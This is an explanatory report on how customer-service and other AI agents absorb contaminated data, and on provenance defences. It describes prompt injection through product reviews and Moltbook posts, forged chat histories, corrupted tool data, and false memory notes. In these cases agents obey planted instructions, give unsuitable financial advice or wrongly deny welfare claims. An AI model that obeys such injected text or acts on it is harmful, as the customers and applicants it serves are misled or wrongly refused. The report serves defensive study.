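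Someone could find the wrong deadlines by comparing the replies with the retailer's own policy. Catching the advice about the plugged-in kettle requires a reader who knows something about electrical safety. Even an expert reader would miss a hidden trait of the kind Cloud and colleagues studied, since every record might be correct and harmless by itself. The retailer could find such a trait only by testing the finished agent, preferably by comparing it with a version trained without the partner's logs.

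Emergent misalignment is probably a minor worry here. The 350 records with bad advice make up 0.35% of the batch, far below the 25% at which it appeared in Wang's health experiment. Even if every reply from the partner were wrong, the share would be only 10%. But that is above the 5% at which the internal warning sign appeared, and if the retailer trained a separate delivery agent on the partner's logs alone, no other data would dilute them. The agent is more likely to cause harm by repeating the wrong deadline, so that a customer with a broken kettle gives up a refund she was entitled to.

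## Shop chatbots that read customer reviews

Even a shop's own website can be an unsafe source for its chatbot, because customers write part of it. Many product pages include reviews and comments, and software that copies a page for a chatbot usually copies those too.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara studied this problem in *plugins*, ready-made add-ons that give a website a customer-service chatbot by connecting it to a commercial language model. An initial poster, *Wild Chatbots* (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues), reported 3,094 websites that used at least one of 20 such plugins. The full study, *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 plugins and found them on 10,417 websites.

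### Finding the plugins

Kaya and colleagues first searched for ChatGPT chatbots in the plugin marketplace for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and found 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, wouldn't run on their test site or couldn't use a website's own content, which left seven. They then used search engines and comparison blogs to find ten more chatbots that work on any website. They left out larger products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they consider less prone to these problems, so their results don't apply to those products.

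Each plugin leaves a recognizable trace in a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page. The researchers looked for these traces in the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 38.3 million domains. By April 2025, the number of websites with these traces had grown from 10,417 to 17,474. The researchers visited 200 of the sites and found that 125 had a chatbot that answered questions.

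### Conversation histories that visitors can alter

A language model doesn't store earlier messages, so the software resends the conversation each time the visitor writes. Eight of the 17 plugins, installed on about 8,000 of the websites, let the visitor's browser supply this history and don't check whether it has been changed, so a visitor can rewrite what the chatbot said earlier. With seven of the eight, a visitor can also add messages that look like the shop's own instructions. In the researchers' tests, this made attempts to misuse a chatbot three to eight times as successful.

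The altered history affects only that visitor's conversation, but it can mislead the shop's staff later. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in its logs. If a visitor used a forged message to make the chatbot swear, the logs would show the swearing but not the message that caused it. Staff might then spend days looking for a fault in the last update. If they trained the next chatbot on those logs, it would learn from swearing that appeared unprovoked.

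### Reviews and product descriptions in one text

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the shop's website automatically, and many repeat this at regular intervals. Kaya and colleagues found that the collecting programs mostly strip out the HTML and keep all the visible text. A product description and the reviews below it, which the HTML had kept separate, become one continuous text.

To see how often this happens, the researchers randomly chose 100 real shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots in those 36 shops questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

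So 13% of the shops, and more than a third of those that displayed reviews, had already exposed their chatbots to text from customers. With a sample of 100, the true share for this plugin could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. The test may also have missed some exposed chatbots, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss individual customers. Shops using other plugins might have a different rate.

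Exposure doesn't mean that any of the 13 chatbots had insulted someone or given bad advice. The earlier poster mentions one case of poisoning among 28 websites that Landerer and colleagues checked, and two more sites at risk, but gives no details.

### From an insulting review to an answer

Suppose the kitchen-appliance retailer installs one of these plugins. Its page for one kettle lists the capacity and colours but doesn't mention descaling. A customer has written underneath: "Only an idiot needs help descaling this kettle. Vinegar, twenty minutes, rinse twice."

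The plugin copies the page as plain text and cuts it into overlapping chunks. In their own simulated chatbot, Kaya and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens with an overlap of 300, so nearly every sentence appeared in two of them. When another customer asks how to descale the kettle, the plugin compares her question with every chunk and retrieves

p* = argmax cos(E(q), E(p))

where *q* is the question, *p* is a chunk and *E* converts a text into its embedding. The chunk with the review scores highest because no other part of the page is about descaling. The formula compares meanings, and the author of a chunk makes no difference to its score.

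The model now has the review in its context. Most current models would probably pass on the advice about vinegar and leave out the insult. A model may also quote the insult as one reviewer's opinion, or copy the review's tone and write, "You shouldn't need help with this, but use vinegar." The customer would then think the insult came from the shop, since the answer doesn't mention a review.

As with any crawled page, the chatbot can keep using a deleted review until the plugin next collects the page. But some plugins copy the visitor's current page straight into the context, so the deletion takes effect immediately. Staff may also have trouble finding the review, because only two of the 15 plugins show them which passages the chatbot retrieved.

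Kaya and colleagues didn't measure how often a chatbot copies a reviewer's tone, and the related evidence is mixed. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more toxic input led to more toxic output. Gemma 7B, an older Google model, had a 98% probability of giving a toxic response to toxic prompts. But the model received those prompts without a shop's instructions or a customer's polite question.

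Retrieval can make the problem worse by favouring certain tones. In *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024), sarcastic passages made up 4.5% of a collection but were the top result in 9.7% to 16.2% of searches, depending on the search software. If the same is true of rude reviews, a chatbot could retrieve them fairly often even when a shop has very few.

A model can also make a review sound more positive than it was. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes tests in which summaries by six language models, most of them small or old, changed the sentiment of 26.5% of the reviews. The researchers then picked examples with extreme changes and showed 70 people either the original reviews or the summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. A shop whose chatbot softens reviews this way is misleading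 its customers about what other buyers thought.

### Reviews that contain instructions

The review of the kettle only sets a bad tone. One that instructs the chatbot to recommend another shop is prompt injection.

Kaya and colleagues tested this second kind on their simulated chatbot, using 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and 35 product pages from a water bottle maker. They added a comment with an instruction to look up a competing brand, then asked the chatbot an innocent question about the product. They checked whether it ran the search and included links from the results in its answer.

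How often the chatbot obeyed the comment depended heavily on where the researchers put the retrieved text. Developers train models to give the most authority to the system prompt and the least to text labelled as tool output. The chatbot obeyed in about 40% of runs when the researchers appended the text to the system prompt and in 13% when they labelled it as tool output. Stricter instructions about the chatbot's job reduced these rates to about a third of runs in the first case and 6% in the second. But only one of the 15 plugins labels website text as tool output, while seven give it the authority of the system prompt.

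Appending the text to the system prompt was especially risky with some of the more capable models, which obeyed the comment in up to 100% of runs. The researchers suspect that these models are better at following what the system prompt contains. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more resistant.

The tool label helps much less with the rude kettle review, because it contains no order for the model to refuse. The retailer can cut the insult from that review and keep the advice about vinegar. It should remove a review with hidden orders entirely and check what else that account has posted.

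### Why models mix up the two sources

Much of the confusion with these plugins starts before the model reads anything. The collecting program removes the HTML, so the model has to guess from the wording where the description ends and the reviews begin. A better model would still have to guess, though it would do so more accurately.

Labelling text by its source helps a model keep sources apart, but not completely. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to identify whether the text it was processing came from the user, a tool or the model itself. When the style of a text conflicted with its label, the activations mostly matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where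 they measured the most.

A model can also mistake one kind of data for another without mistaking anything for an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, separate the two errors. In a simplified notation, let *M* be the model's output, *i* its instructions, *s* the text it should trust, *u* the text from outsiders, and *a* something that an outsider has added:

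M(i, s, u + a) ≈ M(i + a, s, u)

M(i, s, u + a) ≈ M(i, s + a, u)

The first line describes prompt injection in the usual sense, where the model acts almost as if *a* had been in its instructions. In the second line, the model acts as if *a* had been in the trusted text. For example, if a reviewer claims that a kettle has a ten-year guarantee, the chatbot may repeat this to customers as the shop's own claim, even while following its instructions perfectly.

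Choi and colleagues conclude that current agents don't isolate trusted data from untrusted data. In their tests, defences that cut the first error to below 1% still allowed the second in up to half of the attempts. They studied agents that browse the web or write code, so the rates may differ for a shop chatbot. But the general point still applies, because a product page with reviews mixes trusted and untrusted data.

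### The case for keeping reviews

A shop owner could reply that reviews answer questions that product pages don't, such as how loud a kettle is or whether its lid still closes after six months. The manufacturer may not know the answer, and it has little reason to publish an unfavorable one. Amazon has said that its shopping assistant Rufus drew on reviews and customer Q&As as well as product listings. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push*, 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, before Alexa for Shopping replaced it in May 2026. A chatbot that uses only product descriptions would be safer from abuse but much less useful to someone deciding what to buy.

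A middle course is to present reviews as customers' opinions. The retailer's chatbot could say, "Two of the 38 reviewers found this kettle hard to descale, and one recommends vinegar." The shopper then knows that the complaint comes from reviewers and how common it is. Amazon's review highlights are similar. They summarize themes that recur across dozens or thousands of reviews, so one person's insult is unlikely to be included.

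To do this, the plugin has to identify which text is a review. Kaya and colleagues built a tool called UGCBuster that uses a language model to find the parts of a page written by customers, based on clues such as usernames and dates. The shop can then leave those parts out, have someone check them, or include them with a clear label. On three pages from each of ten shops, the tool found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. The test was small and didn't include any attempts to disguise reviews as shop text.

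A shop could also store a neutral version of each review. In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained a model to rewrite passages in a neutral tone. This improved results by about 3% on a test of how well models use text written in different tones. The rewritten kettle review would contain only the advice about vinegar. But the rewriting must not turn a complaint into praise, as the summaries in the San Diego tests sometimes did.

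Attribution mainly prevents the chatbot from presenting a stranger's claim or insult as the shop's own. It doesn't make a review true, and a competitor can still post fake complaints.

### What the plugin makers changed

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the eight plugins about the unprotected histories. Four replied within three days. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the histories to its own servers, where visitors can't alter them, and had tightened its standard instructions for chatbots. These changes protected about half of the 8,000 websites.

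The maker of the second most popular plugin said that some customers' set-ups "rely on the ability to modify messages". It left the weakness in place, but the plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. The other six had not fixed it by the time the paper came out in November 2025.

The researchers also warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about reviews, but neither had acted by then. Altered histories are plainly a security fault, whereas collecting everything on a page is a feature of these plugins. Until the makers separate reviews from the other text on a page, a shop that wants to keep reviews out of its chatbot has to exclude them itself, for example by giving the plugin hand-written product information instead of the whole page.

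## Agents that rely on a compromised tool or agent

A shop can block its support agent from reading reviews, but the agent is of little use without tools that retrieve order, delivery and refund records. Developers therefore build agents to rely on the data these tools return. If that data is false, the agent can give harmful advice even when its language is polite.

### The same conversations with good and bad data

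Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues tested this with financial advice in *AgentDrift* (2026). They replayed real 23-step advisory conversations with ten investors, using seven language models, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At each step the agent could look up market data and news, and its task was to recommend three to five stocks from a list of ten.

Every conversation ran twice, once with correct tool results and once with corrupted ones. The investor's messages were the same both times, so any difference in the advice came from the corrupted data or from chance.

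Each stock had a risk rating *r* from 1 (safe) to 5 (speculative). The corrupted tool showed

r′ = 6 − r

Tesla's rating therefore went from 5 to 1, and the rating of Procter & Gamble, which sells household goods, from 1 to 5. The researchers also changed the volatility figures to match and added three misleading headlines. They then added a fund that triples the Nasdaq's daily swings and labelled it low-risk.

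One of the investors was cautious, had debts and wanted a steady income. In both runs, Claude applied the same sensible rule at the first step and considered only stocks rated 2 or lower. With correct data it recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. With corrupted data it recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, whose true rating was 4.

Wu and colleagues counted a turn as unsuitable if at least one recommended stock was too risky for the investor's stated tolerance. Depending on the model, this happened in 46–78% of turns with clean data and 65–93% with corrupted data. The clean rates are high partly because the list was so short and partly because some investors said they were cautious but then chose risky stocks, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. For Claude, the rate rose from 78.3% to 92.6%.

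The researchers also searched the agents' reasoning and answers in 1,563 corrupted turns for signs of doubt about the data, such as "suspicious" or "data seems off", and found none. In about five of its 230 turns, Claude noticed that the ratings looked reversed but still accepted the false volatility figures. When it cited Tesla's false rating, it usually wrote "risk_score = 1 (highest risk)", which keeps the number but reverses the scale's meaning.

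There are good reasons for the agent's lack of doubt. Its instructions required it to use at least one tool before answering, and developers want agents to rely on tool data so that they don't make things up. A support agent that questioned the order system's data every time a parcel was late would be unusable. Wu and colleagues call the lack of doubt expected behaviour.

### Why the usual score barely moved

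Researchers commonly judge recommendations by a score called NDCG, which measures how well a ranked list agrees with expert opinion:

NDCG = (1/Z) Σₖ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Here rel(k) is the experts' grade for the item in position *k*, and *Z* is the highest sum that any list could reach. Items near the top count more because the logarithm is smaller there.

The formula doesn't take the investor into account, and in this experiment the experts' grades were the same for everyone. The experts graded Amazon about as highly as Verizon, so replacing one with the other barely lowered the score, even if the investor couldn't afford the risk. Claude's score fell from 0.744 to 0.723. Across the seven models, the average ratio of the corrupted score to the clean one was between 0.99 and 1.25, so some models appeared to improve.

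Wu and colleagues then changed the score so that a stock earned no credit if it was too risky for that investor. This made the harm easy to measure, because the corrupted runs scored only 51–74% as high as the clean ones.

### Reading bad data and remembering it

Corrupted data can affect an agent's advice directly when the agent reads the data, or later through the agent's memory. In this experiment, the memory held the investor's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, along with the most recent recommendations.

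One conversation shows how corruption can spread through memory. By the third step of the corrupted run, Claude had already recommended Amazon and Simon Property to a cautious investor. It took its own recommendations as evidence that she accepted moderate risk, and raised her recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate. When she chose Tesla at step 12, Claude raised the recorded tolerance to moderate in the clean run but to high in the corrupted run, where it stayed one level above the clean run until the end.

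To separate the two routes, the researchers gave Claude corrupted tools together with the memory from the clean run, and then did the reverse. They measured how far the recommendations moved away from the clean run with

D = 0.7 K + 0.3 J

where *K* is the share of pairs of stocks that the two lists rank in a different order, and *J* is the share of stocks that appear on only one of the lists. If the lists are identical, *D* is zero.

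| Condition (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Turns with an unsuitable stock | Drift *D* from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 78.3% | 0.174 (between two clean runs) |
| All corruptions together | 92.6% | 0.384 |
| Corrupted tools, clean memory | 94.8% | 0.314 |
| Clean tools, corrupted memory | 83.0% | 0.186 |
| Ratings wrong by one point at most | 93.9% | 0.233 |
| Misleading headlines only | 78.7% | 0.176 |

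Most of the damage came from the agent reading the tool's false data directly, and a clean memory gave no protection. Corrupted memory by itself had only a small effect. It produced a drift of 0.186, hardly more than the 0.174 the researchers measured when they repeated the clean run with Claude, whose answers are partly random. Clearing this agent's memory would have achieved little while the tool was still returning false data.

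The same comparison weakens Wu and colleagues' claim that misleading headlines alone shifted the advice significantly. They tested whether the drift of 0.176 differed from zero, but two clean runs differ by almost as much. The share of unsuitable turns also hardly rose. The headlines may have had some effect, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

The small rating errors are more worrying. The tool's ratings were wrong by no more than one point, the changes to other figures were milder, and there were no false headlines, yet the share of unsuitable turns still rose to 93.9%. A simple monitor that compares each rating with a trusted list and raises an alarm if they differ by more than one point caught every corrupted turn in the main experiment, but it would miss all of these smaller errors. An exact comparison would catch them if the trusted list is up to date.

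Wu and colleagues describe the main corruption as a deliberately extreme stress test, not a realistic attack. Their paper is a preprint, and its experiments used ten investors, ten stocks and ready-made tool results instead of live ones. They ran the tests in the table only on Claude, so the split between reading and memory may differ in other models.

The researchers also ran a retail pilot with five invented shoppers, 20 products and false price tiers. Claude recommended at least one unsuitable product in every turn, yet the usual quality score stayed at 97% of its value with correct prices. The researchers say the pilot is too small to support general conclusions, and they don't report how often Claude recommended unsuitable products when the prices were correct.

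### One false note in an agent's memory

Memory may have mattered so little in the financial test because it could hold almost no false information. The agent could choose only from three levels of risk tolerance and fixed lists of goals and constraints, so it had no way to store a false rule. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose memory held free text and found that a single false note was enough to mislead it.

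Researchers used LangChain, a popular toolkit for AI agents, to build a simulated government AI agent that decides welfare claims. The agent was supposed to approve a claim if the applicant earned less than $40,000 and had a household of more than two people. It worked through 40 invented claims from five regions. At the eleventh claim, the researchers wrote a false policy note into its memory, telling it to deny applicants from Region B who earned less than $30,000.

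In a second version, the agent had to check 80 claims against five conditions, including having a dependent child and two years of residency. The table shows how many of all its decisions were correct.

| Model | Conditions | No false note | False note | False note, with memory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2 | 90.8% | 55.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
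| GPT-4o | 2 | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 100% | 92.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 92.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

With all five models, the note changed every decision it targeted. The small Qwen model wrongly refused 88.9% of eligible applicants from Region B and also made more mistakes on other claims. The larger models mostly confined their mistakes to the people named in the note, which kept their overall accuracy high.

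GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example. Its overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, but its rate of wrongful refusals in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%. An official who watched only overall accuracy would probably have missed the increase. These rates are rough because they are consistent with a group of only about eight eligible applicants, where a single decision moves the rate by 12.5 points.

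The researchers put the note into memory themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could do so. Hossain and colleagues did find that, by default, LangChain and AutoGPT saved notes without checking them, while OpenAI's Agents SDK had no built-in memory.

Their remedy is a small program that checks each note before the agent saves it. The program rejects text from outside sources if it contains phrases typical of an attempt to override policy or isn't in the expected data format. It also rejects any note, whatever its source, that matches a pattern for refusing a whole group of people. The check takes about 0.016 milliseconds and uses no language model.

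With the check in place, four of the five models made the targeted decisions just as they had without the note. With GPT-4o-mini, about one in six of those decisions still differed. The paper also gives a proof that checking an agent's notes as well as its actions prevents any single false note from causing lasting violations. But the proof assumes that the check rejects every harmful note, which is difficult. Hossain and colleagues concede that a reworded note could get past their fixed patterns.

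The design appears to have another gap. A support agent might read a false rule in a partner's reply and write its own note, "Damage claims close after 24 hours." The system may record the agent as the source, and then the two rules for outside text don't apply. The note doesn't single out a group of people either, so the program would save it. To prevent this, the system would need to label the note with its original source.

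### What happened on Moltbook

A retailer chooses its delivery partner, but an agent that browses the open web also reads text written by other agents, whose owners may be unknown.

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People can post there only through their AI assistants (*Agents in the Wild*, 2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. Meta bought the network in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

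An Australian government department commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of what can go wrong when agents from different organisations interact. The study cites a risk assessment that found 506 prompt injection attempts on Moltbook within 72 hours. Sixty of these were copies of one post by the same actor, with instructions in a tagged section addressed to "AI agents reading this". Separately, security researchers discovered that anyone could edit any existing post without logging in. A firm could therefore have checked a post and found it harmless, and its agent could have read a different version an hour later.

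These are observations of attempts, and Reid and colleagues don't say how many agents obeyed. They then give a hypothetical example in which a company's market-research agent reads such a post, follows the hidden instruction and passes it on to other agents in the firm or at a partner. Within hours, agents in organisations with no connection to Moltbook are following the same instruction. Each organisation sees only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to another system, so nobody recognises the pattern.

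Whether an instruction spreads like this depends on two numbers. If each compromised agent passes it to *k* others, and each of those obeys and passes it on with probability *p*, the average number of new compromised agents is

R = k × p

If *R* is below 1, the spread dies out. An agent with ten contacts that each obey 5% of the time gives an *R* of 0.5, but with thirty such contacts, *R* is 1.5 and the spread can keep growing. Reid and colleagues don't report how many contacts agents on Moltbook have or how often those contacts obey, and we can't work out either number from the 506 attempts.

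False information can also spread without hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent argued for a wrong answer in a group debate, and the group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points. On Moltbook, apparent agreement among many agents may mean little, because security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 agents per person.

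Customer-service agents are currently less exposed to this kind of spread. Reid and colleagues conclude from talks with companies that most of these agents have narrow tasks, fixed procedures and answers drawn from the firm's own documents. When several agents take part, one usually hands the whole conversation to the next, and often only one is active at a time. But customers are starting to send their own AI assistants to deal with firms, so a retailer's agent that was designed to talk to people may instead exchange messages with an agent that someone else controls.

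### A false refund rule

The wrong 24-hour deadline for damaged parcels can also reach the kitchen-appliance retailer's agent without any training. The agent asks the delivery partner's system about a broken kettle, and the reply contains "deadline: 24 hours", although the retailer allows 30 days. This doesn't require an attacker. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations can use the same field name, such as "deadline", for different things. The partner might mean the time the retailer has to claim money from the courier.

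The agent tells the customer that she is too late. In a hypothetical week, it handles 10,000 conversations, 200 of them about damaged parcels. Of these 200 customers, 150 write after the first day but within the 30 days, and the agent wrongly refuses them all. If it gets everything else right, its overall accuracy is still 98.5%, although it has turned away three-quarters of the customers with damaged parcels. The welfare experiment followed the same pattern.

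As with the partner's logs, a toxicity classifier would miss these polite replies, and the retailer's other measures might miss them too. If the retailer counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops writing, it would count a customer who gives up after a false refusal as a success. The financial test had a similar problem, because the usual score left out the one thing that mattered to the investor.

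A customer who is insulted knows at once that something has gone wrong, and she may complain or post a screenshot, as Beauchamp did with DPD's chatbot. If the agent instead gives her a false deadline in a friendly tone, she has little reason to doubt it and loses the price of a kettle, which is worse for her than an insult. The firm may see it differently, since one viral insult can hurt its reputation more than 150 refusals that go unnoticed.

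All this is an inference from experiments on investments and welfare claims, not refunds. Support agents may do better than the agents in those tests if the retailer's own policy is in their context and contradicts the partner's reply. The financial agents had no such document, only general knowledge that Tesla is a risky stock.

Comparing the partner's reply with the retailer's policy would catch the false deadline, but this works only where the retailer has its own record of the right answer. If the partner's system shows that a parcel arrived on Tuesday, the retailer may have only the customer's word to check that against.

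## Recording where data came from

The retailer often can't check what its delivery partner reports, but it can record that the report came from the partner. If someone later discovers that the partner's system was faulty, staff can use this record to find the report and everything the agent based on it. The record doesn't make the report itself any more reliable.

### The record for one help article

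Suppose the update of Monday 14 September 2026 includes a new help article with the sentence "Report a damaged parcel within 24 hours." Its provenance record might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Help article 2281, version 3 |
| Source | Delivery partner's chatbot log, conversations 58,201 to 58,212 |
| Author type | Model (the partner's chatbot wrote the replies, and the retailer's summarizing tool wrote the article) |
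| Date | Conversations from 8 to 11 September |
| Permission | Partner contract: the retailer may answer customers with it and train its own models on it, but may not pass it on |
| Transformations | 12 September: a program removed names and order numbers. 13 September: the summarizing tool combined twelve conversations. 14 September: an employee shortened the title |
| Hash | 7c1e…a904 |
| Signature | Valid, from the employee who shortened the title |
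| Trust level | Low: outside source, nobody has compared it with the returns policy |

The trust level is the only entry that is a judgment rather than a fact. The employee's edit doesn't justify raising it, because the employee may have shortened the title without checking the deadline. If the record named only the latest editor, the false deadline would look like the retailer's own rule. The permission entry lists the allowed uses because vague wording isn't enough, as the case of Iruda's developer showed.

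*PROV-DM*, a general data model from W3C, the web's main standards body, can represent most of this. It links items to the activities that produced them, the people or organizations responsible, and the earlier items they came from. It also allows records about the records, which help if somebody falsifies a record.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The common method SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, and changing a single character gives a different code. If staff recalculate the article's hash in October and get the recorded code, the article hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. But anyone who can edit both the article and its record can change the article and replace the hash to match.

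A digital *signature* makes this much harder. The signer calculates

s = Sign(k, H(x))

where *x* is the article, *H* the hash function and *k* a private key that only the signer has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that *s* fits the article. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text.

Neither a hash nor a signature proves that text is true or decent. An insult such as "Only an idiot needs help descaling a kettle" can be hashed like any other text. If a retailer's partner signs all its chatbot's replies and a fault makes the chatbot give false deadlines, those replies will have valid signatures. The signatures are still useful because they show that nobody altered the replies on their way to the retailer.

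Hashes also don't recognize rewording. A blocklist with the hash of the kettle sentence would miss the same sentence with an exclamation mark.

### The 2025 security guidance

Hashes and signatures are central to guidance published in 2025 by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. *AI Data Security* recommends a signed, append-only database, in which staff can add entries but not change old ones. Whoever revises an item signs the new version. Before each training run, the firm checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the firm stops the training and audits the whole database.

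One common way to build such a database is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Here *eₖ* is the new entry and *hₖ₋₁* is the hash recorded with the previous entry. If someone changes an entry from March, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The firm has to sign the latest hash or keep a copy of it elsewhere, because otherwise an intruder could recalculate the whole chain.

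The agencies also advise firms to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. A delivery partner that hasn't noticed its chatbot's fault can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only compromised data the supplier knows about.

Hashes work best for data that shouldn't change. Some public image collections are lists of web links, and when a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. According to the agencies, an attacker could sometimes poison a collection effectively this way for as little as $60. Users of the list can defend themselves by comparing each download with the hash recorded when the list was made.

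The retailer's data are different because new conversations and posts arrive every week, with no earlier trusted version to compare them with. The NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge this problem for web-crawled data and suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if it appears on many websites. This agreement is weak protection when websites copy each other.

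A predictable schedule is another weakness. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so someone can insert false text just before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to remove it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A retailer that collects forum posts every Monday at nine has a similar problem. It could collect them at irregular times and wait a few days before using them, so that moderators have a chance to delete the worst ones.

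The agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this does little against a backdoor, though it may still help against general rudeness.

The guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence firms, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The agencies give no figures on how many organizations follow their advice or how much contamination it prevents.

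### The Data Provenance Standards

The security agencies mainly want firms to detect tampering, while the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit group of large companies, wants firms that exchange data to describe it in the same way. Its *Data and Trust Alliance Release* (2023) proposed eight standards: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each data set also gets a unique identifier.

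Nineteen members, including IBM, Mastercard and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0, which appeared in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of an independent demonstration project, eight of its 22 fields cover where the data came from, six cover how it was created and eight cover how others may use it. With such a record, the retailer would know that a chatbot wrote the replies in its partner's log and whether the retailer may use them for training.

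A record for the whole log doesn't identify the one conversation with the false deadline, though. The standards organization OASIS is developing the scheme further, and its *Call for Participation* sets the goal of labelling data down to databases, tables and columns. A bad reply is usually one row in a table, so the retailer would still need an identifier for each conversation. The new version was still a draft in May, when OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) asked for public comments by 12 June.

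The best evidence on how the standards work comes from IBM, which helped write them. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how IBM asked its staff to fill in the records for several kinds of data, including data with hate speech and profanity. Experts then checked the entries. People generally struggled because of the standards' explanations rather than a lack of expertise. For example, a draft asked whether the data were anonymized, which is hard to answer without knowing several legal definitions. IBM proposed asking instead which privacy tool the staff had used.

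Montgomery (2024), in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*, reports that the average time to approve a data set fell over eight months by 58% for outside data and 62% for IBM's own. But IBM made other technical and procedural changes in that period, and it doesn't separate their effects from those of better provenance records. The figures measure approval speed, and contaminated data can also be approved quickly. IBM says that early observations pointed to better data quality, but gives no number.

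It is also unclear how widely the standards are used. The 19 companies that wrote them may not all use them. Montgomery describes IBM as one of the first organizations to align its internal rules with them.

### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to manage the origin and collection of training data, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. A retailer's agent that answers questions about products and deliveries would not normally be high-risk, but it could become so if the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments. The demonstration project's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that the Act requires documentation of training data, which is too broad for a customer-service agent.

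Privacy law applies to any agent that handles personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm generally has to record why it processes such data and what kinds it holds. If it got a customer's data from someone else, it also has to give her any available information about the source when she asks. This second duty is closer to a provenance record, but it doesn't require a hash or a list of every transformation. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The law may also apply to a firm that fine-tunes such a system, but the summary wouldn't help anyone trace a single bad conversation.

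### Stored claims and supported claims

Provenance records can help with a later investigation, and an agent can also use them while talking to a customer. Suppose the partner's log contains the line "Customer accepts the 24-hour limit," although the customer never said so. The retailer's agent summarizes the log in its notes about her. A week later, the agent tells her, "You agreed to report damage within 24 hours."

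He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose a way to stop this. Their system gives every stored item a type. *Grounded* items are events the system observed itself or reports from authenticated senders. *Derived* items, such as summaries and calculations, keep links to whatever they came from. *Unverified* items include retrieved text that nobody has checked and the model's own guesses. If *D* is the set of items from which the agent made a new item *v*, then

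if D contains an unverified item, v cannot be grounded

Summarizing an unchecked log entry doesn't establish that the customer said it. Even an authenticated message from the partner supports only the claim that the partner reported the customer's agreement, not that she agreed.

Copies don't add support either. The line about the 24-hour limit might appear in the partner's log, a memory note and a weekly summary, which looks like three sources. The system traces each item back to its original sources, or *roots*. If *R(a)* and *R(b)* are the roots of two items, the system treats the items as independent only if

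R(a) ≠ ∅, R(b) ≠ ∅ and R(a) ∩ R(b) = ∅

Two items count as independent if each has at least one accepted root and they have none in common. All three copies lead back to the same conversation, so they can't satisfy a rule that requires two independent sources. This test is stricter than counting websites, as the security agencies suggest, but it works only if the retailer knows where each copy came from, which it usually doesn't for web pages. A competitor who posts different lies from two accounts also creates two roots, and the system will accept both unless it refuses at least one of the accounts as a source.

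Before the agent sends a reply, a separate program looks for stored evidence to support each claim about the agent, the customer or their dealings. The evidence must still be current, and the agent must be allowed to show it to this person. If the program finds no such evidence, the agent has to revise the reply or say that it has no record. The program doesn't check general facts, and it probably doesn't check the returns policy either, unless the agent presents the return deadline as something the customer agreed to.

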